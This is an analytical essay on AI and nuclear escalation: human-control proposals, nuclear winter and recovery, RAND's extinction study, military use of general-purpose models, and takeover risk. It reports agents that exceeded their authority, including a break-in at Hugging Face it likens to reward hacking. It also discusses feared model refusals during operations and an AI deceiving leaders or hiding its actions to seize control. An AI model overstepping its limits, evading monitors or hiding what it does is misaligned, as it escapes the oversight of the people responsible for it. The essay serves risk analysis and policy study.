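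An attacker could exploit leaders' trust in their data by breaking into the networks that carry it. The leaders would still have full authority, but they would base their decisions on false information. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* concludes that cyberattacks that exploit trust in data to impair decisions carry the greatest risk of escalation.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents two sets of proposals from September 2026 for reducing this danger, an American one by Melanie Sisson and a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both take part in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their main proposals.

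Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed red lines that would forbid AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Both proposals address cyberattacks, which the Biden–Xi statement does not mention. If an AI agent entered a rival's nuclear network without orders, that country's leaders could have only minutes to decide whether someone had sent it.

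These rules would still allow a person to order an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command. In Sisson's joint paper, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl had earlier suggested a stricter rule, a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command at all. His rule would protect better against a deliberate attack that the victim mistakes for the start of a nuclear war. It would also restrict both armed forces more, and they might want to keep the option for wartime.

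Kahl warned that such pledges are hard to verify, because AI-enabled satellites and drones can look the same as ordinary ones, and cyberattack software may be on civilian networks. A country that discovered an intruder in its command network might not be able to tell whether a human had authorised it, so the pledge would help much less during an incident than before one.

Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Tsinghua researchers Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) call a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Work on a definition might start with their proposal to break nuclear systems and conflicts down into steps and identify the risks of each. This could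 produce separate rules for warnings and launch orders, which a single phrase about human control cannot provide.

Jiang's last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. One government's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and another government might mistake the response for an attack. The first government could quickly call to explain that the response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The other government would have to decide whether to believe this, since a real attacker could say the same.

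A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military line between the United States and China is useful, because Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a new channel for AI incidents. It will be of little use in a crisis that lasts minutes unless the officers at both ends are allowed to speak without waiting for their leaders.

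### Which routes human control closes

Human control of the launch order would block only one of the six routes to nuclear escalation that Maas and colleagues outlined. A "flash war" between autonomous conventional weapons would also remain possible.

| Route to nuclear war | Effect of keeping a human in charge of the launch order |
|---|---|
| A machine orders a launch | Closes the route, if states keep their promises |
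| Fast weapons rush leaders into a decision | Leaves it open, because the leaders still have too little time |
| A fault in supporting software looks like an attack | Gives people a chance to recognise the fault |
| False information convinces a leader | Gives advisers a chance to question it |
| A cyberattack threatens a state's command of its forces | Leaves it open, and the leader may choose to fire while he can |
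| AI threatens a state's ability to retaliate | Leaves it open, because the fear may be justified |
| Autonomous weapons start a conventional war | Allows leaders to stop before using nuclear weapons |

Human control prevents a machine from launching by itself, which is worthwhile because such a launch would remove every later chance to catch an error, and Petrov's case shows that such a chance can matter. On several other routes to nuclear war, human control lowers the risk to the extent that people recognise mistakes in time. The objection is right that a misaligned system could not launch the missiles itself, but the system could still start a war.

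Suppose the makers of an early-warning program subtract 1,000 points for missing a real attack and 1 point for a false alarm. The program loses fewer points on average by raising the alarm whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,001. This scoring might be reasonable if the alarm only wakes the analysts. If armed forces later show the program's output to the president's advisers, the advisers may take "attack" to mean that one is probably under way. The program would be pursuing the wrong goal for its new job, even though the president would be the one who ordered any retaliation.

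## Whether a nuclear war started by AI would be an existential catastrophe

A nuclear war that began with a false computer warning would burn and starve people in the same way as any other nuclear war of its size. But the cause could affect the size. Leaders who believed hundreds of missiles were coming might fire most of their own, whereas a clash between automated patrol boats might lead to a few nuclear strikes before the governments agreed to stop.

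Either war could kill enough people to be a global catastrophe. Whether it would also be existential depends on what happened to the survivors.

| Outcome | Meaning | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Millions or billions die, but states and industry survive in some places | No, if humanity recovers |
| Collapse | States, trade and industry stop working almost everywhere | Only if it is permanent |
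| Failure to recover | The survivors' descendants never regain the prospects humanity had before | Yes |
| Extinction | Nobody survives | Yes |

Climate and crop models can estimate how many people would starve. Nobody has a comparable model of whether the survivors would rebuild.

### From explosions to famine

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes how a nuclear explosion can cause a firestorm. The explosion's heat can set fire to things kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which sends up a strong column of hot air and smoke.

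The smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the world. The ground then gets less sunlight and becomes colder and drier, so harvests fail even in countries that nobody attacked. Scientists named this effect nuclear winter in 1983.

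In 2022 Lili Xia and co-authors estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They fed climate simulations of six amounts of soot into models of crops and fisheries, and worked out how much food each country would have in the second year.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
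| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with attacks on China as well. That war cools farmland by as much as 14.8°C, and three to four years later the main crops provide about 90 per cent fewer calories. Eos, an Earth science magazine, reports that in a nuclear winter simulated by Joshua Coupe and others, sunlight at the surface falls by around 75 per cent and rainfall by about 58 per cent.

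As the sky cleared, survivors would also be in danger from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The ozone layer normally blocks much of it, but hot soot speeds up the layer's destruction. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports that global ozone losses peaked at about 75 per cent in an earlier simulation of 150 million tonnes of soot. The soot shades the ground at first, but more ultraviolet light gets through as the soot falls out of the atmosphere.

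Xia and co-authors assumed that countries would stop trading food and would use up their stores in the first year. They also assumed that each country would feed as many people as it could and give the rest nothing, which keeps deaths as low as possible without trade. They used population data from 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people. Subtracting the 360 million direct deaths and the 5.3 billion people without food leaves about one billion alive.

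How many people died would depend partly on politics. In the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still grow enough to feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally between countries. Without trade, 2.5 billion people would have no food. In the largest war, there would not be enough food for everyone however it was shared.

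The study leaves out some things that would save lives, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little light, including mushrooms. It also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, sudden frosts, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage to crops, all of which would make the famine worse. It isn't obvious which group of omissions matters more.

### The dispute over soot

Xia and co-authors started with soot already in the stratosphere, so their study did not test whether it would get there. Most studies with global climate models also begin with a chosen amount of smoke at a chosen height, as *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) explains.

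In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires as well. They studied the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* reports that the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but that the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, so the weather soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. But when they started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at about 9 to 13 kilometres, the effects on temperature and rainfall were similar to those in earlier studies. The studies therefore disagree mostly about how much soot the fires would send high into the atmosphere, rather than about how the climate would respond to it.

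*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, suggests that global cooling depends on how much fuel there is to burn. Simulated fires that consumed 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre caused no global cooling. When 100 fires each consumed 160 kilograms per square metre at the same time, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

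The Los Alamos fire simulation covered only about 40 minutes, and one critic points out that smoke can take days to climb into the stratosphere. Huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 provide some evidence for such a slow climb. Sunlight heated their smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot each, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table, and forests burn differently from cities.

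According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling since the 1980s, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. Ross sides with the universities, arguing that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy, but accepts that neither side has been politically neutral. These interests are a good reason to want independent checks, but we can't use them to work out how high the smoke would rise.

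The National Academies' committee did not take a side. It did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about fires, ecosystems and how societies would react. Each step depends on the one before, so the uncertainty grows with each step. The committee also concluded that plausible wars today are far smaller than those in the original studies of the 1980s. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the largest war that Xia and co-authors studied. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

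Both laboratories studied a regional war, so their results offer little reassurance about a large one. A commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, an online essay, estimates that perhaps 100 firestorms would cause a serious nuclear winter. If that rough estimate is right, one firestorm for every 20 detonations would be enough in a war with 2,000 detonations. But many of those warheads might fall on missile silos in open country, where there is far less to burn.

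### Whether the survivors would recover

A billion people is about as many as were alive in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had already begun. Unlike people in 1800, the survivors would have ruined cities full of refined metal. They would also have modern books and people trained in modern science and engineering, so they would not have to rediscover electricity or the causes of disease.

Some places might avoid collapse. Xia and co-authors found that Australia could still feed its people after the largest war they modeled, mainly because its wheat would grow well, and that New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Both are in the Southern Hemisphere, while all the detonations in the National Academies' scenarios are in the Northern Hemisphere. But large numbers of refugees would probably try to reach them, and neither country makes everything a modern economy needs.

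There are also reasons to doubt that humanity would recover. Survivors would lack the working farms, draught animals and stable climate that people had in 1800, and their modern farms would have no fuel or fertiliser. They would also have less coal and oil within easy reach, because earlier generations have used much of it. The cold could outlast the smoke. The National Academies' committee thinks land and ocean temperatures might take decades to return to normal, and mentions the possibility of long-lasting ice age conditions if spreading snow and ice reflected more sunlight.

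War might also return. The committee expects countries to use only about half their nuclear weapons, so survivors who fought over food might still have thousands of warheads. Survivors might also rebuild industry under a permanent tyranny, which could be an existential catastrophe even if the population fully recovered.

Most of these arguments are better reasons to expect a slow recovery than no recovery. Humanity took roughly 10,000 years to get from the first farms to modern industry. Taking that long again would be terrible for everyone who lived through it, but the collapse would not be permanent. Recovery therefore seems much more likely than not, although the evidence cannot show whether the chance of never recovering is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

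In *The Precipice*, published in 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. These figures are his judgements, not the output of a model. If the chance of a large nuclear war within the century were 10 per cent, his nuclear estimate would imply about a 1 in 100 chance that such a war would cause an existential catastrophe. In 2024 he said the danger from nuclear weapons had grown since he wrote the book, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

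### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, studied whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, and they considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

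The RAND report, quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, examines nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. For nuclear war, it considers an AI that a government uses in its nuclear decision-making, one that deceives leaders, and one that gains unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

The researchers then supposed that an AI could launch all the world's warheads, of which there are more than 12,000. They concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would still probably leave survivors. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to reach everyone or to contaminate all the world's farmland.

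This conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. In the discussion of the online essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, its author accepted that more weapons or different ones could make extinction significantly more likely. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so a much larger stockpile is possible.

The other two methods, pathogens and industrial gases, worried the RAND team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality. An AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, and the team could not rule out that it would succeed. The team also found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could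 make the Earth uninhabitable.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to survive and keep operating without human maintenance.

An early-warning program has none of these, although its mistakes can mislead the people who control the missiles. Vermeer writes that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which is good evidence against a software mistake starting a war that killed everyone. But the team left collapse out of its study, so the study gives much less reason to think that the survivors of a nuclear war started this way would recover.

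### An AI that doesn't stop

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, criticised the study for asking how an AI could kill everyone before asking how it could take control. Conquerors seldom kill the whole population. The Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The group argued that once an AI had similarly broken humanity's will or ability to resist, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan", so it would not need one weapon that could reach every island in a few weeks.

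The Observatory also objected that a highly capable AI could use methods beyond the three RAND examined. Anyone listing such a system's options is trying to predict something much cleverer than they are. This is a fair criticism of RAND's general conclusion about AI, but it is weaker against the nuclear finding, because the number of warheads limits what even a very clever system could do with them.

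The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. The figure of 1,150 leaves out soldiers killed in the fighting, and the bombing led to surrender because a German army was already in the country. The occupation ended after five years, largely because Germany's enemies abroad were still fighting. A government that surrendered to an AI might have no allies to free it if the AI controlled the whole world.

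The main difference between a war that AI starts by mistake and a takeover by a capable AI with hostile aims is what happens to the survivors. A hostile AI could keep acting against them, while a faulty warning program would at most continue scanning for missiles if its computers still had power. The survivors of an accidental war could try to rebuild, and try again if they failed.

If the survivors had only a 1 in 100 chance each decade of starting a lasting recovery, their chance of doing so within 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Within 5,000 years, it would be more than 99 per cent. This assumes that enough of them stay alive and that their chances do not get worse with time.

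A capable AI trying to prevent recovery could keep the chance of recovery in each decade close to zero. It might cut off a town's electricity, break up any group that began to organise, or destroy every factory that could make computers. More time would then not help the survivors, and would only give the AI more opportunities to kill them. Such a system would need most of the capabilities RAND lists, including the ability to maintain itself, as well as the strategic awareness that narrow military systems lack.

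### War as an existential risk factor

A nuclear war from which humanity could have recovered might still be an existential risk factor, which is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. For example, a war might destroy the laboratories and health services that would have contained a pandemic 20 years later. If that pandemic killed all the survivors, it would be the existential catastrophe, and the war would be a risk factor for it.

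The RAND report describes this danger too. According to The Sociable, it warns that a much smaller population would be less resilient to later natural disasters, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the war to keep the species going. This considerably qualifies RAND's nuclear finding.

A nuclear war could add more existential risk indirectly, by making other catastrophes more likely, than directly, by leaving survivors unable to recover. As a hypothetical example, if other dangers had a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, and a nuclear war raised this to 12 per cent, the indirect risk would be 2 percentage points. That would be twice the direct risk if the survivors had a 1 in 100 chance of failing to recover from the war itself.

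A nuclear war seems more likely to raise the total risk from other threats than to lower it, but nobody has measured the effect. People who are hungry and afraid of each other would find any global problem harder to solve. Governments that had just fought a nuclear war would also trust each other less, and might rush to build any weapon that might give them an advantage. However, the war might lower some of the other risks. It would probably destroy many data centres and chip factories, which would delay the development of dangerous AI, and the survivors might be more careful with powerful technology.

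### Multiplying the chances

The direct risk of existential catastrophe is the chance that AI causes a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that humanity fails to recover from it. As an invented example, if AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear war each year, and humanity has a 1 in 100 chance of not recovering from one, the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000 over a century.

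| Yearly chance of an AI-caused nuclear war | Chance of no recovery | Yearly chance of an existential catastrophe | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 100,000 |

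The estimate in the first row matches Ord's estimate for nuclear war from all causes, but this isn't evidence that either is right. It is a hundredth of his estimate for unaligned AI. Under the same assumptions, a global catastrophe is far more likely than an existential one, because the chance of at least one AI-caused nuclear war in a century is almost 10 per cent.

The chance that humanity would never recover from a nuclear war is an average over very different wars. Suppose that 1 war in 10 is large, that half of large wars cause a severe nuclear winter, and that humanity fails to recover from 1 in 5 of those winters but always recovers otherwise. The chance of no recovery is then 1 in 100. If soot rarely reached the stratosphere, so that only 1 large war in 20 caused a severe winter, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. If instead false warnings tended to cause large wars, so that half of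 wars were large, it would be 1 in 20.

Being unsure whether humanity would recover does not make the risk small. Someone who thinks the chance of no recovery is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 should use the average, which is about 1 in 20. If the yearly chance of war is 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is then about 1 in 20,000, five times the figure in the first row. The pessimistic possibility accounts for nearly all of that risk, so research that ruled it out would greatly reduce the estimate.

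The chance of war should include only wars that would not have happened without AI, and an estimate of AI's overall effect should also subtract the wars it prevents. If AI added a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war each year but removed a 1 in 2,000 chance by improving warning systems, the net increase would be 1 in 2,000 a year, and the added existential risk would be half what it would be without those improvements. If AI prevented more such wars than it caused, and they were equally destructive, it would reduce the existential risk from nuclear war.

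## General-purpose models inside armed forces

Armed forces now use the newest general-purpose models to analyse intelligence and plan attacks, and alignment researchers worry about these models more than any other systems. The models have some ability to persuade people and to hide what they are doing, so they come a little closer to meeting RAND's four conditions for extinction than an early-warning program does.

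### Confirmed and reported uses

The best public evidence comes from a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), appeal judges in the D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon used Claude "in connection with various military operations".

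*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon also has an unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million of its staff used in the first five months. It began with Google's Gemini, and Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August, according to Vincent's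 *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In March Admiral Cooper confirmed that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data, but DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he didn't identify any of them.

Newspapers reported that the main AI tool the US military used in the Iran war was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images with other intelligence and proposes targets. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that Maven, which included Claude, produced hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic and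 Palantir declined to comment. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the regional command also used Claude to assess intelligence and simulate battles. *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* (The Decoder) cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Guardian's claim is about the whole system, so Claude may not do either job.

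On-the-record statements support part of this. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said "our products are integrated with Anthropic" (Bloomberg, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026). In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that all the work on Maven had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him comparing how Maven's users liked ChatGPT and Grok.

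| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| American forces used advanced AI tools against Iran | Their commander said so |
| Maven used Claude | Karp and Michael said so |
| Claude helped to find and rank targets in Iran | Newspapers cite unnamed sources |
| AI contributed to an attack on a school in Minab | Newspapers cite officials, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry |
| A general-purpose model fired a weapon by itself | None |

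*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) states that the attack on the school on the first day of the war killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If they are right, the most likely faults are bad data and automation bias. Nothing in the reports suggests that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

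The campaign as a whole looks more like a case of misspecification, though people chose the measure. A system can find targets quickly without bringing the war closer to an end. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November.

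Less is public about other countries' use of these models. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that, according to Anthropic, an adversary linked to Iran used Claude to try to target American naval forces. Both sides in the same war may therefore have used one company's models.

### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake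 could be.

Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the bombing of Iran began within hours. The Pentagon had six months to replace Claude, and *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the armed forces kept using it in the war.

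The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Claude had already refused to answer some questions from researchers at another agency. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

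Michael, at the Pentagon, worried that a model might refuse an order during a raid, or that a rogue developer might secretly train it to mislead its users. Anthropic worried that a model might kill the wrong people. In both cases, the system wouldn't do what its users intend, and neither risk is specific to Claude. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing it with ChatGPT or Grok wouldn't solve the problem.

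OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes", but says it kept some restrictions. OpenAI (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the models run only in the cloud, and the company won't put them on edge devices (computers at the point of use, such as one inside a drone). OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that check how people use the models. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed person as saying that one company's agreement calls for human oversight whenever AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission.

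How well a restriction works depends on who can enforce it. Anthropic's restriction was only a term in a contract. The company couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Claude Gov did include a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. OpenAI's arrangement would be considerably stronger if it works as the company describes. Even so, a classifier might not recognise a forbidden use from the request alone, because a list of targets looks the same whether an officer will review it or a drone will attack everything on it.

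### What remains of the objection from narrowness

The objection that narrow systems are too limited relied on limits that engineers build into a machine. A missile interceptor, for example, cannot write to an admiral under any settings. A language model's limits are mostly permissions, which an administrator can change in an afternoon. The model can already write the message and needs only email access to send it.

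General-purpose models are also free of some of the five limits. They can work on many tasks, try another approach when one fails, and reason about what people believe, as they did when they bluffed each other in simulated nuclear crises. But they cannot resupply weapons or reach everyone. So the objection still holds against extinction by force of arms, but its claim that military AI is too simple to outwit anyone is no longer true of all the AI that armed forces use.

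People who assess the risks of military AI can no longer assume that a system lacks strategic awareness without testing for it. The models in Maven aren't necessarily trying to outwit anyone. Military versions may differ from public ones, and an officer who asks for a summary of satellite reports gives a model little scope for long-term plans.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Events in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, gave reason to test agents carefully. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced AI, agents exceeded their authority in 10 of 122 runs.

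In these cases, the Hugging Face agents kept going when a barrier stood between them and a good result. The cases also suggest that an agent rewarded for results in training may treat the limits of its assignment as another obstacle, though people tend to assume it will stay within them.

In the British test, agents exceeded their authority in about 8 per cent of 122 runs. At that rate, if runs were independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 similar tasks would be 82 per cent. But with so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, and it would change with the tasks and the model. The result is not an estimate of how often a military agent would exceed its authority.

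People contained the agents in both cases, and neither case involved a military system. It is also unclear whether any agent sought power for its own sake. The break-in at Hugging Face was closer to reward hacking than to an attempted takeover. That is reassuring about the agents' goals but less so about military use, because a military agent that entered a rival's network to finish its assignment could alarm the rival just as much as one seeking power.

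### Whether military access makes a takeover easier

An AI that tried to take control from humanity would need some way to overcome people who resisted. Bogosian's argument implies that giving the AI a place in an army would not help it, because an AI able to defeat humanity could obtain weapons anyway. Turchin's point about large robotic armies suggests that it would help, because the AI would only need to be clever enough to take over an existing army, not to build one.

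Both can be right, because they concern systems of different ability. Suppose an AI is trying to take power. Let *a* be its chance of getting the weapons it needs without help, and *b* its chance of winning once it has them. Without military access, it succeeds with probability *ab*. If armed forces have already given it the weapons, it succeeds with probability *b*, so access raises its chance of success by *b*(1 − *a*). The figures below are invented.

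| System | Chance of getting weapons (*a*) | Chance of winning with them (*b*) | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderately capable AI | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Superintelligent AI | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Access makes the moderately capable system 100 times more likely to succeed, but it makes almost no difference to the superintelligent system, as Bogosian said, and none to the interceptor, which cannot use it. Moderately capable systems will also probably exist before superintelligent ones, so armed forces could create a danger years before an AI could get weapons by itself.

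The value of *b* depends on how many people an army still needs. To use an army of soldiers against their own country, an AI would have to persuade or deceive a great many of them, and some would refuse. Replacing soldiers with robots removes that obstacle. *b* is probably close to zero for every existing model, because armed forces still depend on people to run and supply nearly everything they own. Models also have modest access today, since reading intelligence reports and ranking targets gives them much less control than commanding weapons would.

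Military access seems to add little to takeover risk at present, but it could add much more if armed forces automate their units and put general-purpose models in charge of them. Even a failed takeover attempt could be a disaster. A moderately capable AI with only a one-in-ten chance of success might still kill large numbers of people before soldiers stopped it. If it used one country's weapons against another, the country attacked might not realise that no government had ordered the attack.

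### Competition and the time for testing

States might put these systems in charge sooner than they would like because they fear falling behind. In this invented example, two rival states each choose whether to test a new military AI for 12 months or 3. The longer test leaves a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure and the shorter one 5 per cent, and a state whose system fails loses 100 points. A state that fields its system first gains 6 points, while its rival loses 6. The table gives the expected result for the state that is choosing.

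| | Rival tests for 12 months | Rival tests for 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Test for 12 months | −1 | −7 |
| Test for 3 months | +1 | −5 |

Each state scores 2 points higher with the shorter test, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose it and get −5, although both would have got −1 if they had tested for a year.

The result depends on how harmful leaders think a failure would be. Shortening the tests gains a country 6 points but raises its risk of failure by 4 percentage points, so it stops being worthwhile if a failure would lose the country more than 150 points. A leader who thought a failure could start a nuclear war would test for a year even if the rival did not. Leaders who expect only an embarrassing mistake will hurry, and they may not find out which kind of failure they face until it happens. Leaders may also fail to count the harm their own failure would do to the other country.

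The United States shows signs of hurry. Hegseth's January strategy ranked the risk of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that, according to newer suppliers, getting onto classified networks once took 18 months or longer and now takes less than three. Much of that process is security and paperwork, so the shorter wait doesn't prove that anyone has cut tests of how the models behave, but it does leave less time for them.

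Michael also wants to use several companies' models at once, because the industry leader changes "every month". That gives testers more work. If four companies each released a new version every three months, and one team needed two months to evaluate each version, evaluating a year's releases would take 32 months of work. The Pentagon would need three teams to keep up, whereas one team would be enough for a single supplier.

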